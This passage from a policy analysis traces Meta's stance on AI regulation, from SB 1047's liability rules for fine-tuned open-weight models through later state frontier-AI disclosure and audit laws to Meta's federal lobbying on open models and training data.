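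This danger was real in the bill's early form, which counted a modified copy of a covered model as a "derivative model" however much a third party had changed it, and required the original developer to guard against its misuse. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May 2024, Wiener said he was considering changes to this definition. Under the 5 June text, a copy was no longer a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than a quarter of the compute used to train the original. The Assembly committee replaced that fraction with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with at least that much compute became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties themselves.

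The committee doubted that its own line was in the right place. For a model just over the threshold, the original developer would have to answer for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It compared a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's own statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens:

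13 × 10^12 ÷ (2 × 10^5) = 65 million

A third party could therefore begin to change the model with about one 65-millionth of its training data, but would take over responsibility only after using roughly 20 million times as much compute as that initial change required. A compute threshold is a sensible way to identify when someone has built what amounts to a new model, but it can't be used to identify when someone has made a safe model unsafe.

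In August Wiener added a cost test, which Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* describes as an exemption for anyone who spends less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. The final wording went further by counting a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The definition therefore no longer covered the cheap modifications that worried Meta.

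Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Somebody else then fine-tunes the model to help people make a biological weapon. If compute costs $1 per 10^18 operations, the price implied by the bill's two thresholds, the responsibility falls like this:

| Fine-tuning by the third party | As introduced, February 2024 | Text of 20 June | Final text |
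|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (5 × 10^22 operations) | Original company, for a derivative | Original company, for a derivative | Original company, but only for its own model and the decision to release it |
| $20 million (2 × 10^25) | Original company, for a derivative | Original company, for a derivative | Original company, for a derivative |
| $40 million (4 × 10^25) | Original company, for a derivative | Third party, as a new developer | Third party, as a new developer |

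Cheap fine-tuning is the more worrying case, because a small group bent on killing people is unlikely to spend $20 million on compute. The February bill required the company to decide first whether it could make what Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after modification and with a margin for safety. If the company could not make that determination, it had to put safeguards in place to prevent people from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm. This was close to impossible for open weights. The bill placed no obligations on the person doing the fine-tuning, though criminal law would still apply.

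Under the final bill the person doing the fine-tuning still owed nothing, and the altered copy was no longer a derivative. The company that released the original model could probably still have been held responsible. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "materially enable" a critical harm, and the definition of critical harm included harms that the release itself materially enabled. Its tests also had to consider fine-tuning, so a court would have asked whether the company acted carefully before it published the weights. The company would have had a good defence if it had fine-tuned the model on dangerous biology itself, found that this added little risk and kept its records. Testing only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests would have left it with a weak defence. It could not have used its licence to shift this liability to users,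 because the bill voided such terms.

The final bill required the attorney general to show that a developer had broken one of its duties, so developers were not automatically liable for harm done by anyone who downloaded their models. The trade association CCIA (2024) claimed on 23 August that the bill resembled holding engine designers "automatically liable" for any harm done by a car someone else built. A company's lawyers might still reasonably have worried about the phrase "materially enable", and no court ever ruled on the liability clauses.

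People on both sides compared AI models to cars. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University said that a car company is responsible for a seat belt that fails, while Midha said Wiener wanted to hold manufacturers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Midha's version is closer to the facts of the example, but liability under product law often depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the modification. Fine-tuning that removes refusals is already so common that a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable.

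### Whether the bill would have deterred open release

Sherman's last main objection was that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and so would discourage companies from publishing their models. He added that startups would suffer because they build on models they couldn't afford to train themselves.

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. The AI Alliance, a coalition Meta had helped found, attacked it in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The committee had tried to settle the matter in June by limiting the duty to derivatives the developer controlled, and it assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". But its proposed wording also listed "a covered model" without specifying whose model. The final bill closed that gap, which fixed the problem for Meta's published weights. Cloud companies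 still had to be able to shut down the machines of customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was a more serious deterrent, and no amendment removed it. The bill would have made open release harder than closed release for the same model. For example, two companies might have equally capable models that could help a novice make a weapon if their safeguards were removed. The company with the closed model could argue that its safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. The company that wanted to publish its weights could not make that argument, so it would have to weaken the model, make its safeguards much harder to remove, or keep it closed.

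Wiener's reply that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing" is correct but doesn't quite answer Sherman's objection, because a rule can discourage something without banning it. A better answer is that the extra burden falls only on models that are dangerous when altered, and that it reflects a real difference between open and closed release. If open release of such a model is riskier, a safety law that treated both alike would ignore that risk. Sherman's objection was strongest for borderline models, where a cautious legal department might have kept a harmless model closed.

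SB 1047 would have affected startups indirectly. Wiener said the bill did not cover them, and its threshold of $100 million of compute per model almost certainly excluded them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents feared companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, leaving small firms without them. This was plausible, but Meta was giving the warning and would also decide whether it came true. Meta announced a closed flagship model in April 2026 even though SB 1047 was not law, so liability under that bill was not its only reason to close a model.

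Others shared Meta's worry, and some of them wanted a law. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported the goal of responsible AI development but thought the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains and publishes models, and Hugging Face hosts models, so all three have a stake in openness, though they don't share Meta's commercial position. They asked for duties in proportion to the risk and a clearer meaning for "reasonable assurance", a phrase Wiener dropped a week later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had registered with the Assembly committee in June as willing to support the bill if Wiener amended it.

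### Supporters, amendments and Meta's refusal to bargain

Wiener answered his critics mostly by pointing out how narrow the bill was. He said it covered a handful of future models and required large labs to do testing they had already publicly promised. Y Combinator, a startup investor, had claimed in a letter it circulated that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener correctly called this false, since the criminal risk was for lying in a sworn certification. But the perjury clause made the claim more plausible, and removing it barely weakened the bill.

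Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also said the bill would drive companies out of California. This argument was weak because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its head office to Texas. He added that companies had made the same threat over California's 2018 privacy law and had not carried it out.

Two AI safety groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, sponsored the bill together with Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, endorsed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of recklessness, supported it largely for its whistleblower protections. He told The Markup that the bill would have either prevented a safety violation he said he saw in 2022 or led an employee to report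 it promptly. In that incident, he said, Microsoft tested an OpenAI model on a few thousand users in India without approval.

Other researchers opposed the bill, including Meta's Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, according to Fortune (2024). Russell Wald, Li's colleague at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that the August amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source communities. He understated their substance, since the negligence standard and the changes on derivative models altered who could be sued and for what. But Wiener did write the amendments largely with Anthropic in mind.

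Anthropic had sent the Assembly a list of proposed changes on 23 July. It wanted the state to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, with less enforcement beforehand, and to drop plans for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener removed the division from the bill and accepted several of the other proposals. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI opposed it and wanted federal rules.

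Meta took a different approach from Anthropic's. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times in August that the company agreed with Wiener's goals but that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". When the amendments came out a week later, Meta declined to discuss them. Wiener had just changed the bill on several of the points in Sherman's letter, and if those had been Meta's only objections, one would expect the company to say which were now settled. Meta may have been negotiating privately, but its public conduct suggests that it wanted no bill of this kind.

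### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the wiki article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

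Newsom's call for evidence resembles Sherman's point about missing standards. Sherman had written that governments and industry were still working out how to test models, and Newsom similarly pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing. Newsom's complaint about settings is like the common industry argument that the state should regulate how AI is used. The trade group NetChoice (2024) had urged him in a coalition letter to veto the bill because it "regulates model development instead of misuse".

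Little in the rest of the message supports Meta's position. Newsom said nothing about open models or about who should be responsible for a modified one, which were the most distinctive parts of Sherman's letter. His main objection, that the bill left out smaller dangerous models, ran against Meta's interests. A law that covered such models would reach more of the Llama series, while SB 1047 would have covered none of the models Meta had released by then. Newsom also rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and said that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

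His reasoning isn't very convincing on its own terms. If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to add them to the law, not to leave out the large ones. Compute is a crude measure, but the bill allowed the state to update it every year. The objection about settings fits poorly with the harms in question, since someone designing a pathogen doesn't need to use the model in a hospital or a bank.

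The effect of Meta's opposition is unclear. Newsom had warned in May, a month before Sherman's letter, that over-regulating AI could put California in "a perilous position". By September he had also heard from Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Meta helped make the opposition look broad, and its point about open models gave startups and academics a reason to join, but there is no public evidence that it changed Newsom's mind.

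After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a framework for frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year.

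## State frontier AI bills after SB 1047

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent academic opponent of SB 1047, to lead his expert group with two colleagues. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations, and New York and Illinois later enacted laws very similar to SB 53. As far as the public record goes, Meta opposed none of these bills in its own name, but trade groups it belongs to objected to all three.

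### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must all publish a basic report when they release a new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize the catastrophic risks they assessed and what they found. These larger developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

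The bill was stricter in July 2025. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the concessions Wiener made to opponents. He dropped the requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which leaves outside testers with less protection than employees.

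SB 53 treats open and closed models almost alike. Its definition of "deploy" includes letting other people modify or copy a model, so publishing weights requires the same report as selling access. CCIA and TechNet, which both count Meta as a member, joined the California Chamber of Commerce in asking for a clause that would exempt developers from duties for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The September text had no such clause. Responsibility for modified models had been the subject of Meta's best argument against SB 1047, but it mattered much less under SB 53. If a stranger fine-tuned a published model and used it to kill 60 people, the developer might have to report the incident, but SB 53 would not make it pay for the deaths. The developer could still face an ordinary negligence suit.

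Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears on the committee's list of supporters and opponents, which includes Anthropic as a supporter. Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) also reported that Meta and OpenAI had not publicly opposed the bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta spokesperson Christopher Sgro said the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction."

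KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* cites that statement as evidence that other developers "got behind Wiener's effort". This is too generous, because Meta praised the law when its praise could no longer help pass it. Government Technology lists Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents of "the bill" in a passage that discusses both SB 53 and SB 1047. That description fits SB 1047, which both companies opposed, but it would conflict with the committee's list and with Politico if it referred to SB 53.

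### New York's RAISE Act

Both houses of the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still pending in California. Like SB 53, it defined frontier models by training compute and required a safety plan and incident reports. But it would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* called the bill arguably more ambitious than the California law and reported that it would mandate safety testing.

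The AI Alliance (2025), which Meta had helped found, wrote to the legislature's leaders on 10 June. It argued that the bill would make developers of open models liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent", because the people who deploy the models control how they are used. It predicted "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. The argument and some of the wording are close to those in Rob Sherman's letter against SB 1047. The similarity doesn't show that Meta wrote the Alliance's letter, since the Alliance has many members who share a view of open release.

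The Alliance reasonably objected that developers would have to foresee every use of a published model. Its warning that startups might take on duties of their own by building on frontier models was weaker. According to the National Law Review, the bill did not hold companies liable for simply adding a layer on top of a frontier model, and it did not require a kill switch. CCIA (2025) also asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that it would hold developers responsible for uses they could not control.

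Hochul largely gave the industry what it wanted. In December she struck out the bill's text and proposed a replacement nearly identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement was also dropped during the negotiations. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, was celebrating her signature by 20 December.

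We found no public position on New York's RAISE Act from Meta itself. Its trade group Tech:NYC, which also represents Google, strongly urged a veto, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE. The spending shows that Meta cared about the outcome, but it doesn't show which outcome Meta asked for, since companies lobby to amend bills as well as to kill them. Given what Tech:NYC and the Alliance were saying, it would be surprising if Meta had been asking Hochul to sign the June text.

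### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 copies the common framework and adds an audit requirement that California and New York had both removed. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own safety plans. Most of the rest of the law takes effect in 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and lawmakers made clear that it creates no new civil liability.

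Most of the argument was about the audits. NetChoice (2026), another trade group that Meta belongs to, testified that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models. Senate Republican leader John Curran said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then specified who could do the audits and what the audits had to cover. TechNet was still unhappy because it thought auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

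This objection resembles Sherman's 2024 complaint about standards that didn't exist, but it is weaker here. Under SB 1047, the question would have been whether a developer had taken reasonable care, while an auditor in Illinois can check whether the company did what it promised. NetChoice has a fair point that some terms in the law, such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk", are vague.

Open weights were only a minor topic. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told CNHI that small companies building on open models could fall under the definition of a frontier developer. He also worried about what audits would cost startups. The $500 million revenue threshold addresses most of these concerns for now, but Kudon expects more AI companies to pass it as the industry grows.

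OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for Illinois's SB 315. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against, according to the Daily Herald, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. No public position from Meta was found. When the House passed the bill, a reporter asked Google, xAI and Meta for comment and got no immediate reply, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. The press coverage does not show whether Meta registered a position with the legislature.

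### California's rules for auditors and Utah's failed bill

Illinois had required audits before there was an established profession to do them. California set rules for auditors first, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, a voluntary class of state-credentialed auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from doing audits that companies need to comply with state law.

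Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but hiring one can reduce their legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 also requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest and keep their records for ten years. Because the laws regulate auditors, they need no compute threshold and don't specifically affect open weights.

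The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the group feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. Again, no public position was found for Meta, but this evidence comes from news reports and legal summaries, so it is weaker than Meta's absence from the committee's list on SB 53.

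Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, failed even though its duties were modest. It used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. A chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably reach would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill apparently gave open weights no special treatment.

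HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. The White House was by then trying to stop state AI laws generally, so its letter is poor evidence of what AI companies thought of HB 286. We found no public position from Meta on the bill.

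### Meta's recorded positions

| Bill | Threshold and main duties | Open weights | Meta's own position | Industry groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million revenue; safety plan, model reports, incident reports | Nearly the same duties as closed models | None registered; "a positive step" after signing | CCIA and TechNet opposed unless amended | Signed September 2025 |
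| RAISE Act, New York | Compute threshold; as passed, a safety plan, testing and incident reports within 72 hours; later rewritten to resemble SB 53 | Critics of the June text feared liability for other people's uses | No public position found; lobbied on bills like it | Tech:NYC, AI Alliance and CCIA opposed the June text | Signed December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Close to SB 53, plus annual outside audits from 2028 | Nearly the same duties as closed models | No public position found | NetChoice opposed; TechNet objected to audits | Signed July 2026 |
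| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | No compute threshold; rules for auditors, no duty to hire one | No particular bearing | No public position found | Business Software Alliance opposed | Signed September 2026 |
| HB 286, Utah | 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million revenue; safety and child protection plans, incident reports | No special treatment reported | No public position found | None reported | Died in the Senate, 2026 |

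### Why disclosure laws met less resistance

SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a court could have second-guessed the developer's judgment after a disaster. SB 53 lets the developer decide what risk is acceptable, as long as it publishes its approach and follows it. This removes the two worst problems SB 1047 posed for a company that wants to publish weights. The state can't forbid a release based on its own assessment of the risk, and the developer isn't responsible for every derivative others make.

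SB 53 also has much lower penalties than SB 1047 would have had. SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of training a model, and violators could also have owed damages. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to have a safety plan.

Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. Meta had published its own safety framework in February 2025. A company that already follows such practices gives up little by accepting the law, and it gains some assurance that a competitor can't quietly abandon its safety plan.

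The RAISE Act is the best evidence that the content of these bills mattered. Industry groups strongly opposed the June text, and Hochul's version aligned New York with a California law that Meta had already called a positive step. Wiener's approach probably helped too. According to Politico, he appealed directly to the large AI companies and worked with Newsom's office, drawing on an expert report the governor had commissioned.

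But the trade associations objected even to SB 53, partly because it exempted small developers of potentially dangerous models. They also complained about trade secrets, whistleblowers and what they called "a possible paperwork error", which have little to do with open weights. Opposition fell mostly among the AI companies.

### Two readings of Meta's record

After SB 1047, OpenAI moved further than Meta toward supporting state AI bills. It opposed SB 1047 and stayed publicly neutral on SB 53, then supported SB 315 and both California audit bills. It has also endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as a route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. So its support is partly strategic. Anthropic came to cautiously favour SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before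 it passed and testified for SB 315. Meta has not publicly supported any of these bills while they were pending.

Meta's conduct on SB 53 gives some reason to doubt that it opposes safety regulation as such and has learned to leave the unpopular work to trade associations. In 2024 Meta at first let TechNet speak for it on SB 1047, but it wrote to lawmakers itself once the bill looked likely to pass. SB 53 was at least as likely to pass in 2025, and there is no sign of a similar letter. Meta also called SB 53 a positive step, which a company opposed to every safety law would probably not have done, although it risked little by praising a law that had already passed. Objections from Meta's trade groups in California, New York and Illinois give some support to the view that it opposes all such regulation, but those groups also speak for other companies.

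The other reading is that Meta objects to particular bill designs, especially those that could block open release or make Meta liable for modified models. This fits its letter on SB 1047, its reaction to SB 53, and the opposition of Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance to the first version of the RAISE Act, if they spoke for Meta. It explains the opposition to the Illinois bill less well. An audit of a company's own promises is no harder for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, yet NetChoice and TechNet objected to it. OpenAI, which has also released open-weight models, supported the bill. If openness were Meta's only concern, it could have supported the bill too without giving up much.

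The second reading is still the better one, although Meta itself only tolerates disclosure laws; it doesn't help pass them and belongs to groups that fight them. The evidence even for this qualified reading is limited, because Meta is on record in its own name about only one of the six bills. California may soon provide a clearer test. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered faster work on the audit laws and, according to Mondaq, raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". If Meta objects only to designs that burden open release, it should accept the verifiers and oppose any kill switch that has to work on published copies of a model.

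## Meta's turn toward the Trump administration and its federal requests on open models

Meta was asking the federal government not to restrict open models well before it courted Donald Trump. After he returned to office, Meta made almost the same request but argued for it quite differently.

### What Meta asked for under Biden

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, invited comments in February 2024, and Meta (2024) replied the next month with almost fifty pages. Meta's first recommendation was to minimize restrictions on open models. If American companies couldn't publish their models, Meta argued, other countries would supply models instead, and those might not reflect American values.

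Meta cited as precedent the export controls that the United States once placed on encryption in web browsers and later mostly withdrew. The comparison works well when foreign developers can supply equally good products, because controls then only drive customers away from American companies. It works less well for a model better than any available abroad, which is the kind a government would most want to examine before release.

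Meta also opposed "hard law" for the time being and wanted governments and companies to agree on testing standards first. It wrote that training compute was not a useful proxy for risk over time, because someone could fine-tune a smaller model into a dangerous one with far less compute. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047 six months later, but he used it to argue for covering more models.

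In the comments, Meta took two positions that look surprising now. It asked for adequate funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing advanced models, and wanted the institute to work faster. It was also more guarded about openness than Zuckerberg would be in his letter that July. Meta wrote that not every model should necessarily be open, and that it had limited access to Audiobox, an audio model, because people might use it to impersonate voices. It added that publishing an expensive model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all". Meta's later move to closed models is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's more sweeping statements, but it is consistent with what the company had told the government.

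NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. NTIA wanted the government to measure how long open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones, to set thresholds for action, and to compel audits and disclosures if appropriate.

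Meta avoided restrictions on current models, which was what it most wanted. It got no promise about later models, and compulsory audits would be the kind of hard law it had asked the government to delay. NTIA also conceded that, under its approach, evidence of a serious risk might appear only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. That delay matters most with open weights because a developer can't recall them.

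Nothing in the record shows that Meta led NTIA to this view. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had already found the research on marginal risk inconclusive, so NTIA could easily have reached the same view from that research without Meta's help.

### The turn toward Trump

Meta opened Llama to national security agencies before its turn toward Trump, though people often count the decision as part of that turn. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) reports that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the news showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open weights.

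That same month, while Biden was still president, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security work. Embarrassment over the Chinese report explains the timing at least as well as a wish to please Trump does, though this too is an inference.

The approaches to Trump himself began after the election. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago on 27 November 2024 and gave $1 million to his inaugural fund before the end of the year. However, the Wall Street Journal report it links to attributes the gift to Meta.

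On 2 January 2025 Meta announced that Joel Kaplan would take over from Clegg. On 6 January it named Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship and a friend of Trump's, to its board. The next day Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on what users could say about subjects such as immigration and gender. He attended Trump's inauguration two weeks later. In October 2026 the Washington Post revealed that Meta had also given $5 million toward Trump's White House ballroom.

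These acts are well documented, but the motives behind them are not. They show that Meta wanted the president's goodwill, and Anastasakos calls Zuckerberg a "MAGA ally". It is natural to suspect that Meta offered money and friendlier policies in exchange for lighter regulation, but the acts don't show that Trump promised anything in return or that Meta was seeking his goodwill because of AI. Meta also had a federal antitrust case to fight and wanted to end a long quarrel with Trump over alleged censorship. Apple, Nvidia, Google and Palantir also gave to the ballroom.

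Some of Meta's agenda also predated its turn toward the Trump administration. In the last recommendation of its comments to NTIA, Meta had asked the Biden administration to protect American companies from unfair treatment by foreign regulators.

### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in a national AI Action Plan. Meta gave its submission to Casey Newton, who reports in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* that most of it argued for open models. Meta warned that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race with China and let companies like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, set the standard for the world.

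Newton thought Meta was using DeepSeek to justify a policy it had wanted all along. Meta's comments to NTIA support this view, because Meta made much the same argument in them a year earlier, when few Americans had heard of DeepSeek. Newton also pointed out that Meta left out the Chinese military's use of Llama, the most awkward fact for its case.

PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists the other requests. Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible. It also wanted an executive order declaring that training AI on public data is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission. It complained about the cost of differing state rules, an issue Meta later campaigned on separately.

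The submission didn't contain the word "safety", by Newton's count. This is the clearest documented change in Meta's approach to AI policy, since a year earlier the company had asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute. Meta probably made much of this change to suit its audience. Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Google and OpenAI each used the word only once in their own submissions. Meta was still working on safety, having published its Frontier AI Framework a month before, but it seems to have decided that the subject would not help its case.

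The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One heading was "encourage open-source and open-weight AI", and many people were surprised to find this among the top priorities, according to VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority*. The White House left the choice between open and closed release to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Skadden interpreted this as a strong preference for openness in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

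The plan gave Meta about as much on its main request as a plan can. Because it was not a law, a later administration could drop it without Congress's approval. Open weights were under no export controls at the time, so Meta mostly gained reassurance that none were coming.

Meta's request for federal use had a more limited result. PYMNTS's *Meta Offers Llama to Feds to Speed Government AI Adoption* reported that on 22 September 2025 Meta announced an arrangement that made Llama easier for every federal department and agency to obtain. Meta had asked for agencies to be told to prefer open models to closed ones, but the arrangement only lets them choose Llama.

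Skadden noted that the plan did not address copyright, although several developers had asked for a declaration of fair use. Trump commented on AI training himself, and Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers his remarks, but they did not have the force of an executive order. Even an order would have settled less than Meta hoped, because the courts decide what counts as fair use and Trump could at most have told the government's lawyers which side to take.

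This pattern is hard to attribute to Meta's influence. The White House published more than 10,000 comments, and *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (Washington Technology, 2025) found many kinds of companies and academic bodies praising open models. The French developer Mistral had also asked for support for them. By then DeepSeek had made American open models a question of national competition, which gave the administration its own reason to favor them. The White House stayed silent on fair use, where Meta, OpenAI and Google all wanted the same thing but more than 400 Hollywood figures had signed a submission against them. Meta did well on open models, where it had many allies and few organized opponents, but its new friendship with Trump did not win it the harder request on fair use.

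### The open letter of July 2026

A year later, Chinese companies had released open-weight models that rivalled the best American systems, and some officials in Washington were considering restrictions on open weights, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. On 24 July 2026, Meta and 24 other organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

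The signatories wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of the weights after release. Zuckerberg was less frank about the dangers in his essay a few weeks later and did not mention this loss of control.

They never explained what would make a restriction timely rather than premature. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is a sensible rule only for a product its maker can recall. NTIA had at least proposed to work out indicators and thresholds in advance, so that the government would know what evidence should prompt it to act.

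By August, more than 200 organizations had signed a later version of the letter. They included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, and that he has suggested that Chinese-made models violate US rules. Neither position amounts to a ban on open models. His complaint about Chinese models is over how their makers obtained the technology, and a government could punish a company for stealing frontier technology while still letting everyone else publish their weights.

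The letter's signatories accept part of this distinction, since they agree that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. The disagreement is about which methods count as theft and whether anyone should have to pass a review. Meta has reason to fear a mandatory review because, like SB 1047, it would probably stop more open releases than closed ones even if it treated both alike. Anthropic isn't a disinterested party either, since it sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open ones.

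### Training data and distillation

Zuckerberg published his August 2026 essay seventeen days after the letter. His requests on open models were mostly about how American companies may train them. According to Reuters, he said the United States had to rethink its rules on data use and distillation if it wanted to lead in open-weight models.

Zuckerberg complained that American labs face many data restrictions that foreign labs do not, but he didn't name any or propose a particular change. Meta had been making versions of this request for more than two years. In its comments to NTIA, it compared generative AI to the camera and the printing press and said people were responsible for how they used it. In 2025 it asked for the executive order on fair use. Zuckerberg's complaint in 2026 suggests that the company still hadn't got what it wanted.

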